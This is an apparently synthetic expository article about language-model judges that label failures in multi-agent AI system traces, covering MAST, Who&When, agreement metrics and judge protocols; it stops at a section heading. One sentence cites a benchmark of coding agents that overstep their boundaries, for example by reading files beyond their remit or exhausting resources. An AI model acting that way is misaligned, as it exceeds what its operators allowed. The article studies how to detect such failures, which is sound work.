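# Language-model judges as annotators of failures in multi-agent systems

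## Traces, judges and measures of agreement

In a multi-agent system built on language models, several agents take turns working on one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. One agent might write the plan while others search the web, write code or check the result. Every run produces a trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order. A step is one agent's turn in the trace. Some logging software divides the trace further into spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool.

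Finding out why a run failed requires reading its trace, and researchers now often give this task to another language model, called a judge. Three datasets from 2025 shaped this work. In MAST, one model labels fourteen failure modes in 1,642 traces. Who&When is for finding the responsible agent and the decisive step, and TRAIL is for finding and classifying every error in a trace.

### A failed run in six steps

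Suppose a user asks how many more people lived in Alder than in Birch at the 2021 census. Alder and Birch are fictional towns, and the correct answer is 6,400. A planner, a web searcher and a checker attempt the task.

| Step | Agent | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | Asks the web searcher for the 2021 population of each town |
| 2 | Web searcher | Opens a page on Alder and reports 45,300, the 2021 figure |
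| 3 | Web searcher | Opens a page on Birch with two figures, 31,200 for 2011 and 38,900 for 2021, and reports 31,200 |
| 4 | Planner | Subtracts, gets 14,100 and asks the checker to verify |
| 5 | Checker | Redoes the subtraction, opens neither page and approves |
| 6 | Planner | Submits 14,100 |

Someone labelling this trace has three questions to answer: what kind of failure occurred, which agent was responsible, and at which step.

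Labellers need to choose from a fixed list of failure modes so that they use the same words for the same kind of failure. One trace can contain several failure modes. This run plausibly contains two, a misread tool result and a check that skipped the part most likely to be wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Who&When, gives a rule for labelling the agent and the step. It calls an error decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one would have turned the failed run into a success. Where several errors pass this test, it takes the earliest. Steps 3 and 5 both pass, step 5 because a checker who opened the Birch page would have seen the newer figure. Step 3 is earlier, so the labels are "web searcher" and "step 3".

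The failure only becomes visible at step 6. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this point the final failure step, and it can come well after the decisive step. A real case from Who&When, which *DeFA* (2026) uses as an illustration, follows the same pattern. A web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The human annotation places the error at step 16.

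Small changes to a trace can make the rule hard to apply. If the planner had asked in step 1 for "the population" without giving the year, a reasonable person could blame step 1. The rule also depends on a corrected run that usually never takes place. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for instance, the judge reasons about the corrected run from the log without carrying out the correction.

### What a judge receives and returns

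A judge is usually a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. To find which agent and step caused a failure, the Who&When prompt includes the user's problem and the log, and in half of the experimental settings the correct answer as well. The judge returns an agent's name, a step number and a reason. The prompt also instructs it to name one agent even if no agent made an obvious mistake, so confident attributions and guesses have the same format.

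To identify the kind of failure, Cemri and Pan (2025), who built MAST, give the trace, definitions of the failure modes and some examples to the judge, which returns a verdict on each mode. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) records each error with the identifier of the span where it occurred, a category, the supporting evidence, a short description and an impact level.

The correct answer helps a judge locate a failure. A judge who knows that the census answer is 6,400 can subtract it from 45,300 to get 38,900, then look for where the system lost that number. The trace helps even more. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three judge models only the system's final response and the correct answer, and they disagreed about the finer failure labels. Such disagreement is to be expected, because a judge who sees only "14,100" and "6,400" cannot tell a misread census table from an arithmetic error.

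### Why people automate the reading

*MAESTRO* classes about 75% of the observed failures as silent, meaning that the system finishes normally and returns something plausible, and the problem appears only when a person inspects the output. Error logs are therefore not much use for finding these failures.

The traces are long, averaging more than 15,000 lines in MAST. In TRAIL, they average about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for web-research tasks and about 617,000 for software-repair tasks. The longest TRAIL trace has 7.5 million tokens, more than any of the models tested could take in at once.

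Annotating traces by hand is slow. Cemri and Pan's experts spent more than 20 hours each on 150 traces. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total for the 184 failures in Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure, even though most of those logs have ten steps or fewer. This is partly because reading the log isn't enough. If an agent failed to find something on the web, the annotator has to visit the site to see whether the information was there. TRAIL's annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to almost two hours.

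In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) expect the problem to grow with the systems, because the more agents depend on one another, the further an early mistake spreads and the harder its origin is to see. They call the manual search for the responsible agent and step inefficient and unscalable. One pass of a judge over a log from the hand-built system in Who&When used about 17,000 tokens, which costs very little compared with half an hour of an expert's time.

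### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

Cheap labels are only worth having if they are right, so researchers compare them with reference labels, the answers against which they score the judge. People usually write these. Take one failure mode and 100 traces, of which 6 contain the failure according to the reference:

| | Reference: present | Reference: absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
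| Judge: present | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge: absent | 3 | 91 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of traces on which judge and reference agree. Here they agree on 3 failures and 91 clean traces out of 100, so accuracy is 94%. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 3 out of 6. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, also 3 out of 6. The false-positive rate is the share of clean traces that the judge wrongly flags, 3 out of 94. This judge is 94% accurate, but it misses half the failures and half of its flags are wrong.

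Cohen's kappa is an attempt to put this into one number by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each label. The judge and the reference each label 6% of the traces "present". If their labels were independent, both would be "present" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the traces and both "absent" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for a total of 0.8872. With an observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

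Judges with the same accuracy can have very different kappas. A judge that never flags anything also scores 94% on these traces, but its kappa is 0. If the failure were present in half of the traces, a judge with three misses and three false alarms would still have 94% accuracy, but its kappa would rise to 0.88. Cemri and Pan's judge has an accuracy of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.77. Those figures are consistent if the judge and the human labels each mark a failure as present about 15% of the time.

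When a trait is rare, overall agreement is mostly agreement that it is absent, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. Kappa corrects for this, but it can fall close to zero even when two raters agree on 85% of cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared the model Gemini-3-Flash with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.85 for violations in reading files but −0.02 for exhausting resources, which hardly ever happened. The paper attributes the low value to a mechanical effect of rarity on kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a model's labels on 25 traces. They accepted nearly all the labels and seldom disagreed with each other, yet their overall kappa was 0.067.

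I think the rarity of a failure excuses a judge's low kappa less than it first appears to. Suppose people flag 2 traces out of 100 and the judge flags 2 different ones. They agree on 96% of traces, and kappa is −0.02. The judge found neither of the failures that people flagged, so the low kappa is fair even though it looks harsh beside 96%.

 

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports a substitute, PABAK, which sets chance agreement at one half and therefore equals twice the accuracy minus one. It does no better, since the judge that never flags anything gets a PABAK of 0.88. For rare failure modes, precision and recall are more informative than either measure if they are reported with the number of real cases. That number matters because a recall of 3 out of 6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 88%.

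### Guessing as the baseline for agent and step accuracy

Agent accuracy is the share of failed traces in which the judge names the same agent as the reference label, and step accuracy is the share in which it names exactly the same step. Neither measure corrects for chance, so the reader has to compare scores with a baseline, and the natural one is the accuracy of guessing without reading the trace. The census run has three agents and six steps, so a blind guess gets the agent right one time in three and the step one time in six. A judge with 20% step accuracy on traces that short is barely better than guessing, whereas 20% on traces of 100 steps is twenty times better.

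Zhang and colleagues publish random-guessing baselines for Who&When. On logs from automatically generated teams, which have at most ten steps, random guessing picks the correct agent 29.1% of the time and the correct step 19.1% of the time. On logs from the hand-built system, some of which reach 130 steps, the figures are 12.0% and 4.2%. The 12.0% looks too low. A uniform guess among that system's five agents is right 20% of the time, so 20% is the safer baseline there.

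In the hand-built system, the web browser agent makes more of the decisive errors than any other agent. Always blaming it, without reading the trace, is therefore a stronger baseline than picking an agent uniformly at random.

### Debugging one run and counting over many

An engineer with one failed run wants to know what to fix. If a judge attributes the failure of the census run to step 5, the engineer rewrites the checker's instructions. That may help, but the web searcher keeps picking figures from the wrong year. For debugging, the label has to be right, or at least close, for the individual trace.

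A developer with a thousand runs may instead want to know how often each failure mode occurs, or which agent fails most. Those estimates can be accurate even when individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors balance. In the table of 100 traces, the judge missed three of the six real cases and flagged three traces that did not have the failure. Because these errors offset each other, its estimate of prevalence, the share of traces in which the failure mode is present, was exactly right. The errors may not balance in the next batch.

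Zhang and colleagues argue that their judges are more useful for counting how often each agent is at fault than for judging single traces. On the logs from the hand-built system, all three of their ways of running the judge agreed with the human labels on which agent was most often at fault, and two of the three also agreed on the top two agents. This is thin support, because it covers only the ranking of four agents in one system, on 58 logs, and a judge can rank agents correctly while getting the rates badly wrong.

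A judge's estimate of how often a failure occurs is also harder to check than a single label. An engineer who doubts a label can read the trace at that step, or correct the step and rerun the system. Checking a percentage requires the judge's recall and false-positive rate for that failure mode, measured on traces like the ones counted, and for a rare mode those rates are estimated from a handful of real cases. MAST, Who&When, TRAIL and later datasets can be used to test whether the counts are accurate.

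## MAST: one model labels fourteen failure modes in 1,642 traces

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a list of fourteen failure modes. The name also refers to a set of 1,642 traces labeled with those modes. Cemri and Pan presented both in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The traces come from seven agent frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT, for instance, imitate a software company, with agents playing the managers, programmers and testers, while the AppWorld agents operate simulated phone apps. The tasks come from eight benchmarks of programming, mathematics and general assistance, and the agents run on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude.

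People wrote the list of failure modes, but o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, did nearly all of the labelling. The dataset's reliability therefore depends on how closely o1's labels match people's, and the evidence for that agreement is weaker than the published figures suggest.

### How people arrived at fourteen modes

Six experts first read 150 traces without a predefined list of failures. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers write notes on what they see, group the notes, and compare the groups with more cases until further cases add nothing new.

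A list that makes sense to the people who wrote it may still be hard to apply, so three annotators tested it in rounds. In each round they labelled the same five traces independently, compared their labels, discussed the disagreements and revised the definitions. An earlier version of the list, in the workshop paper *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups and came from a study with four annotators. The final list has fourteen modes in three groups, and Cemri and Pan report that the annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

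| Group | Failure modes |
| --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; step repetition; loss of conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset; failing to ask for clarification; task derailment; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; mismatch between reasoning and action |
| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

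In one ChatDev run, the user wanted a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as Qd4, but the agents delivered one that accepts pairs of coordinates. This is disobeying the task specification, a system design failure. In an AppWorld run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required format for the login name but did not pass it on to the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with a wrongly formatted name. This is withholding information, a form of inter-agent misalignment. In a ChatDev example of poor verification, a reviewing agent did little more than check that the code compiled before approving a chess program that still had bugs.

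The census run is harder to classify. A judge could label the check at step 5 incomplete verification, because the checker opened neither page, or incorrect verification, because it approved a wrong answer. No mode covers misreading a tool result, which was the web searcher's mistake at step 3. The closest is disobeying the task specification, since the planner had asked for 2021.

Other researchers have run into the same limits. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), MAST's modes could not adequately describe 39 of 50 failures sampled at random from GitHub. This is a hard test for MAST, because many such failures arise while people build and maintain the software, outside any conversation between agents. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) replaces the fixed list with failure codes derived from each system's own traces. These codes should fit each system better, but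 they make it harder to compare systems.

### How o1 labels a trace

o1 receives the trace, the mode definitions and some worked examples, and marks each of the fourteen modes yes or no. Any number of them can be yes.

Cemri and Pan compared o1's verdicts with those of human experts on a held-out set, which normally means traces that played no part in developing the judge. They tried the judge with and without the worked examples:

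| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| o1 with examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

If 160 of 1,000 verdicts concerned real failures, a share consistent with the table, then without examples o1 would find 99 of them, miss 61 and raise 47 false alarms. With examples, it would find 123, miss 37 and raise 25 false alarms, reducing total errors from 108 to 62.

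The examples reduced both misses and false alarms. They more likely showed o1 what the human annotators counted as a failure than simply made it readier to mark one. Greater readiness alone would have raised recall but probably lowered precision. Step repetition, for instance, means needless repetition, but the reader has to judge which repetitions are needless. An agent that reruns a search after a timeout repeats a step for a good reason. The annotators had talked through their disagreements, and a worked example can convey some of what they decided better than a one-sentence definition can.

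Even with examples, o1 misses nearly a quarter of the failures that people flag. Errors also add up across the fourteen labels on each trace. If 6% of labels are wrong, a trace has 0.84 errors on average, and if the errors were independent, only about 42% of traces would have every label right.

This makes the 94% easy to misread. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an agent should consult a stronger model, uses MAST's modes and gives the 94% as a reference point for its own judge, which agreed with a human check on 87.5% of 40 traces. To agree, the judge had to pick the same main failure mode for each trace as the human check did. This is harder than answering yes or no about a single mode when the right answer is usually no, so its judge may well be the better one despite the lower figure.

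### The cost and the case for the pipeline

Labelling cost between $0.37 and $4.14 per trace, depending on the system, or about $2,900 for the whole dataset. One person working at the pace of TRAIL's annotators would need roughly 820 to 1,100 hours to label the same traces, not counting verification.

Besides price, Cemri and Pan cite consistency and scale as reasons to use a model as the judge. Before MAST, there was no common vocabulary for the failures of multi-agent systems, so one study might call a failure a "communication problem" and another might call it a "planning problem". A single judge with one list applies the same definitions to every trace, whichever framework produced it. Carefully reading 150 traces was enough to write the list, but comparing seven frameworks across several models and kinds of task takes far more traces than six experts can label.

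The traces, the labels and the judge are public so that other people can check and reuse the work. The judge can output reasons for its verdicts, which a developer can check against the trace. The main label file contains only a 1 or a 0 for each mode, or a blank where no label is available, so anyone who doubts a label has to reread the trace.

In a post written with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to ITBench, a benchmark in which agents handle IT work such as diagnosing outages. They point out that a 14% success rate doesn't show an engineer why an agent fails. Using the MAST labels, they found that runs by Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes per trace, while runs by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Incorrect verification appeared almost everywhere, so the post recommends requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an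 agent marks a ticket as resolved. Because agents often lost track of whether they had finished, it also recommends having ordinary code decide when they stop.

These are sensible changes, and an engineer could make them without trusting every label, because a failure mode that appears in nearly every trace will stand out even if the judge mislabels many traces. The two case studies in the original paper are less encouraging, because Cemri and Pan conclude from them that many of the failures need more complex solutions than the ones they tried.

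### What the validation covers

Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a public database entry, redistributes o1's labels for 1,242 traces and describes o1 as calibrated to a kappa of 0.77 with human experts. Cemri and Pan do not give the size of the held-out set used to calculate that kappa.

The paper's other numbers leave the size of the held-out set uncertain. The text refers to 21 human-labelled traces, the dataset overview lists 210, and the public release contains 19. If the held-out set had 10 traces, it would contain 140 verdicts and about 22 real failures, and a recall of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.90. With 210 traces, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.81. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the fourteen verdicts on each trace are not independent.

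The 19 released traces are of little use for checking the judge. They come from four rounds of annotation, which used lists of 18, 17, 17 and finally 14 modes. The same code may mean different things in different rounds, so the labels can't be pooled. Only about five traces have human labels under a 14-mode list, which gives about 70 verdicts per annotator.

Rounds this small also make the human kappa of 0.88 sensitive to a single disagreement. With 70 verdicts, it would mean that two annotators disagreed about twice, and one more disagreement would lower the kappa by about 0.05. The annotators had also argued over the definitions in earlier rounds. People who had only the written list would probably agree less often, and o1 has only that list and the worked examples.

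The paper has conflicting accounts of how well its method carries over to new systems. Cemri and Pan developed the list of failure modes from five frameworks, then tested it on two others, OpenManus and Magentic-One. In the introduction, they present a kappa of 0.79 on those two systems as validation of the judge, o1, but in the section describing the test, 0.79 is the agreement between human annotators. The second account is probably right, since it comes with the procedure. If so, the test is good evidence for the definitions, which people applied to unfamiliar systems nearly as consistently as to familiar ones, but it does not show how well o1 applies them.

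One pooled figure can also hide large differences between systems. In the Stanford AIMS Lab data, the share of verdicts that o1 marked "present" ranges from 8.8% for GPT-4o with AppWorld to 20.6% for Claude with AG2, a toolkit for building conversations between agents. If o1 had the recall and false-positive rate implied by the validation table on both systems, about 89% of its flags would be right for Claude with AG2, but only about 69% for GPT-4o with AppWorld. This is because false alarms make up more of the flags when real failures are rarer.

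The same applies to the failure modes, since the validation table covers all fourteen together. If each mode occurred in 16% of traces on average, 1,000 traces would contain about 2,240 real failures. A mode that occurs in 2% of traces would account for 20 of them. If the judge missed all 20, its overall recall would drop by less than one percentage point. Cemri and Pan publish a percentage for each mode, but a reader can't tell from the validation table which percentages to trust.

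The figures also don't carry over to other judge models, because the published kappa was measured for o1 with a particular prompt. Cemri, Pan and colleagues offer the judge as a Python package, and their tutorial runs it with GPT-5, which is stronger than o1 and may well label better. A user who needs to know the package's accuracy has to label some traces by hand.

Some of the traces are also hard to check. *MASIF* (2026), a study of failures that stay hidden inside a run, took only 1,048 traces from MAST after removing those that had no verifiable outcome or that its researchers could not reproduce.

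### Modes that look alike

Some failure modes tend to occur in the same traces. Cemri and Pan calculated the correlation between each pair of modes, and the highest was 0.63. If two modes each occurred in 16% of traces, a correlation of 0.63 would mean that about 69% of the traces with one also had the other. They take the generally lower correlations as a sign that the modes are distinct, but warn that an automated judge may confuse the causes behind the correlated ones.

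When an agent acts without a fact that a colleague had, the colleague may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped the message from the conversation history. These are three different modes in MAST, and each calls for a different repair: new instructions for the colleague, new instructions for the agent, or a fix to the code that manages the history. Because the symptom is the same in all three cases, a judge has to find out whether the colleague ever sent the message and whether the agent still had it when it acted, which may mean connecting two passages thousands of lines apart.

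The labels alone don't show whether two modes really occur together or the judge tends to mark both when it sees one. One ChatDev run in the dataset has marks for nine of the first twelve modes on the list (eight in another public copy of the data, which differs on whether an agent ignored another's input). Five of the other nine runs in the same batch have no marks for any of those twelve modes. The run with nine marks may have had many separate failures, or the judge may have marked one failure under nine modes.

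The comparison on ITBench has the same weakness. Cemri and colleagues interpret GPT-OSS-120B's 5.3 modes per trace as a cascade, in which a small mismatch between reasoning and action sets off further failures. That is plausible, and the gap between 5.3 and 2.6 is too large to come from a few wrong labels. But a judge that marks several similar modes for each mistake would also produce a high count. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read a sample of the traces and count the separate mistakes.

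Confusing one mode with another matters less when a developer looks only at the three groups. Withholding information and ignoring it both belong to inter-agent misalignment, so mistaking one for the other doesn't change that group's total. But loss of conversation history belongs to system design, so mistaking it for either of the others puts the failure in the wrong group.

A correct MAST label marks a failure mode as present somewhere in the trace, but it doesn't identify the agent or step, and the mode may not have caused the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues separate fatal modes, such as not knowing when to stop, from benign ones that also appear in successful runs. For the census run, an engineer could learn from the labels that verification went wrong, but would still have to find the web searcher's mistake at step 3.

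## Who&When: finding the responsible agent and the decisive step

An engineer with MAST labels still has to find the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test whether a judge can find it. The dataset contains 184 failed runs. Human experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run and gave their reasons. In 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The step score is low partly because the problem is hard and partly because of how the experiment presented the logs.

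### What makes an error decisive

Write τ for a run and Z(τ) for its outcome, where 1 means failure and 0 means success. Suppose agent a acted at step i. Let τ(a, i) be the run that would have followed if that agent had acted correctly at step i and everything afterwards had played out from there. Then:

(a, i) is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(a, i)) = 0

The decisive step is the smallest i that passes this test, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. In the census run, steps 3 and 5 pass. Step 4 does not, because the planner's subtraction was already right.

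"Acted correctly" has to mean correcting a mistake. If any better action counted, the planner could have written 6,400 at step 1, and the first step of every run would be decisive. *DeFA* makes this requirement explicit by defining the decisive step as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed.

The definition works less well when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose the web searcher had also misread the population of Alder. Correcting either figure alone would still leave a wrong answer, so neither mistake is decisive. The checker would have caught both by opening the two pages, so step 5 becomes the decisive step and the checker takes the blame for the searcher's errors. Without a checker, no step would be decisive.

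The definition also treats the corrected run as having one outcome, but language models often act differently when run twice from the same point, so a corrected run might succeed seven times out of ten. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, allows for this. The judge names a step and a replacement action, the software resets the environment to its state just before that step, and the agent continues from there several times. The judge's score is the fraction of these replays that succeed.

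*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead records the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step. For example, if the planner had left out the year at step 1, the origin would be step 1. But if the searcher would have picked the 2011 figure even with the year in the request, correcting step 1 would not have saved the run, and step 3 would still be decisive.

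### The failed runs

The questions come from two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that need web searches, files and reasoning, and AssistantBench consists of time-consuming tasks on the web. Two kinds of system tried to answer them:

| | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed runs | 126 | 58 |
| From GAIA | 98 | 30 |
| From AssistantBench | 28 | 28 |
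| Agents per run | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Steps per log | 5 to 10 | 5 to 130 |

The algorithm-generated runs come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents to suit the task. The hand-crafted runs all come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files and write code. Zhang and colleagues count 127 systems in total, but the variety is limited because nearly all of them are teams assembled by CaptainAgent, and the long logs all come from Magentic-One.

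The logs differ in length partly because CaptainAgent could run for at most 10 rounds and Magentic-One for 30. Magentic-One's logs also include steps that don't count as rounds.

### How the experts labelled them

Three experts labelled the logs in three rounds, which took 84 hours. First they labelled logs independently and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30%, depending on the annotator. Then they discussed and voted on the doubtful labels. Finally they checked one another's work, disagreeing about 20% of the time at first, and settled the differences by discussion. Researchers who later relabelled part of the data found more doubtful labels than the experts had.

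The experts read the log and judged what would have happened if a step had been corrected. They did not rerun the system with the correction, so each label is an untested prediction. For *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, annotators checked a random sample of 30 labelled runs by replacing the labelled step with a corrected one and resuming the agent from there. This check is harder with Magentic-One, because the web pages that its agents visited may have changed.

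The written guideline for the experts also differs from the formal definition. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about testing suspected errors by rerunning the system, reproduces the guideline. It tells annotators to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, then the step where that agent made its first mistake. The formal definition starts with the earliest decisive step, which then determines the agent.

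The two procedures often give the same answer, but they can differ. Suppose the web searcher had opened a page about a different Alder at step 2, noticed, and then found the right one. Taken literally, the guideline gives step 2, the searcher's first mistake, while the formal definition gives step 3, because the searcher had recovered from that mistake. An annotator with common sense would probably choose step 3 as well, but a judge can apply the definition correctly and still fail to match the label.

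### Three ways to run the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried three protocols, which differ in how much of the log the judge receives at a time. In the whole-trace protocol, which they call all-at-once, the judge receives the question and the entire log in a single call. For the census run, a good judge would compare the searcher's figure of 31,200 with the two figures on the Birch page, then return "web searcher" and the number of the step where the searcher reported 31,200.

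The step-by-step protocol is a loop:

1. Give the judge the question and the log up to step i, starting with i = 1.
2. Ask whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution.
3. If the judge answers yes, stop and return step i and the agent who acted there. Otherwise, move to the next step.

On the census run, the judge answers no after reading the planner's request and again after reading the Alder figure. At step 3 it reads the Birch page and the searcher's report. If it detects the wrong year, it answers yes, and the loop ends after three calls, before reaching steps 4 to 6. If it misses the wrong year, it probably passes the next step too, because the subtraction there is correct. It may then flag the checker at step 5, or flag nothing, in which case the protocol returns no answer.

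In binary search, the judge sees a stretch of the log and chooses which half is more likely to contain the most critical mistake. The program keeps that half and repeats the question until one step remains. For the census run, the judge first chooses between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6. If it picks steps 1–3, it then chooses between steps 1–2 and step 3, so two correct choices lead to step 3. If it starts by picking steps 4–6, perhaps because the wrong total first appears there, the search can't return to step 3.

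The prompts also differ in what counts as the error. The whole-trace judge must identify the agent directly responsible for the wrong solution and that agent's first mistake, much like the guideline for human annotators. The step-by-step judge must identify any error that could hinder the work, and the binary-search judge the most critical one. None of the prompts includes an instruction to imagine a corrected run, although that is the formal test for the decisive step.

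The compute each method uses depends on how many steps the judge has to read. For a log of 130 steps with the error at step 60, ignoring the short instructions that go with each call, the whole-trace judge reads 130 steps. Binary search takes up to eight calls, but the judge reads fewer than 260 steps in total because each stretch is half as long as the last. The step-by-step judge rereads the earlier log on every call, so it reads 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 steps before it reaches the error. *CatchBench* (2026), which tests when an agent failure can be caught, uses the whole-trace protocol for its main comparison partly because it needs only one call per run.

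Mistakes also add up in the two protocols that require a series of judgments. A binary-search judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time must choose correctly seven times to find one step among 128, so it succeeds about 21% of the time. A step-by-step judge that wrongly flags one clean step in twenty has a 90% chance of reaching step 3 but only a 5% chance of reaching step 60. The step-by-step prompt instructs the judge not to be overly critical, which should reduce false alarms but probably lead to more missed errors.

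Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the whole-trace judge picks the responsible agent and the step-by-step judge then examines only that agent's steps. On the census run, if the first judge picks the web searcher, the second examines only steps 2 and 3. This removes false alarms about other agents. But if the first judge picks the checker, the second can't find step 3, so the hybrid's step accuracy can never exceed the first judge's agent accuracy. The hybrid also takes more compute, because it adds the whole-trace call and because the step-by-step judge reads further into the log when fewer false alarms stop it early.

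### The results from 2025

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the judge. Without the correct answer to the question, which engineers usually don't have either, the accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Protocol | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess, as published | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
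| Whole trace | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

The 53.5% and 14.2% at the start of this section come from different protocols. The first is the whole-trace judge's accuracy at identifying the agent, and the second is the step-by-step judge's accuracy at identifying the step. Each is an average over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer. A developer who uses one protocol to find both the agent and the step has to accept a lower score on one of them.

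On the algorithm-generated logs, the whole-trace judge found the decisive step 13.5% of the time without the answer and 12.5% with it. Both figures are below the published 19.1% for random guessing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some of their methods did worse than chance.

The 19.1% for random guessing looks too high, however. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, merged consecutive steps by the same agent in these logs and still had 7.5 units per log on average, so the logs must average at least 7.5 steps. With that average and between five and ten steps in every log, a uniform guess would be right at most 15% of the time. The whole-trace judge probably did about as well as guessing, which is still a bad result because it had read the log.

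On the 58 hand-crafted logs, the three protocols' step accuracies ranged from 3.5% to 8.8%, or from two correct steps to five. Guessing would get between two and three right on average, and five or more about one time in ten. All three protocols were poor at finding the decisive step in long logs, but their results are too close together to show which was best.

### Counting steps

Part of the whole-trace judge's difficulty was counting. Its prompt listed the log entries with the agents' names but no step numbers, and the judge had to count them starting from zero. Step 3 of the census run would therefore be number 2. A judge that understood the failure but counted from one would answer "web searcher, 3", which names the right agent but the wrong step, because number 3 is the planner's subtraction.

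Ma and colleagues found that the whole-trace judge named steps beyond the end of the log in 20.6% of the algorithm-generated cases and 13.8% of the hand-crafted ones. Numbering the steps raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 15% to 40% on the algorithm-generated logs and from 6% to 21% on the hand-crafted ones, while agent accuracy hardly changed. Since the judge and the labels stayed the same, this is strong evidence that much of the 2025 result came from the format of the log.

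Near misses remain common in later experiments. *DeFA* reran the three protocols on all 184 logs with three models from 2026. The whole-trace judge named the labelled step about 16% of the time, and either that step or one next to it about 46% of the time, so it chose a neighbouring step nearly twice as often as the labelled one.

### Why one protocol finds agents and another finds steps

The whole-trace judge named the right agent in just over half of the logs, well ahead of the other judges. It has the advantage that its input includes the end of the run, so it can distinguish early mistakes that mattered from ones the team later corrected. An agent also usually acts several times, so the judge can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. When given the correct answer to the task, it had 54.3% agent accuracy and 12.5% step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs, so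 in at least 41.8% of them it named the right agent but the wrong step.

The step-by-step judge does not have to count, because the program knows which step the judge has just read. It also examines one action at a time, so a small error is less likely to get lost in a long log. But it has to decide without knowing what happens next. If the planner's opening request is a little vague, for example, the judge may flag it even though the searcher then understands it correctly. The protocol then stops at step 1 and returns "planner", which is scored as wrong on both the agent and the step.

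Binary search is a compromise between the other two methods, and its accuracies mostly fell between theirs. The judge sees more than one step at a time, but it sees less of the log as the search narrows.

This pattern has partly held with newer models. In *DeFA*'s reruns, the whole-trace judge named the right agent about 62% of the time, compared with 41% to 47% for the step-by-step judge. The step-by-step judge was still better than the whole-trace judge at finding the decisive step, but binary search was now the best of the three, at 32% to 38%. *CatchBench* found that the best protocol for locating the error in the 126 algorithm-generated logs varied between models. Binary search raised the accuracy of Mistral, one of the weakest models, from 13.5% to 21.4%, but cut that of Qwen3-32B from 34.9% to 12.7%. A ranking of protocols measured with GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide for other models.

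In the original experiments, the judges also did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a reason from the prompt. The whole-trace judge's agent accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 52.7% to 45.3%, and the step-by-step judge's step accuracy fell from 20.4% to 16.0%.

### The correct answer, the length of the log and near misses

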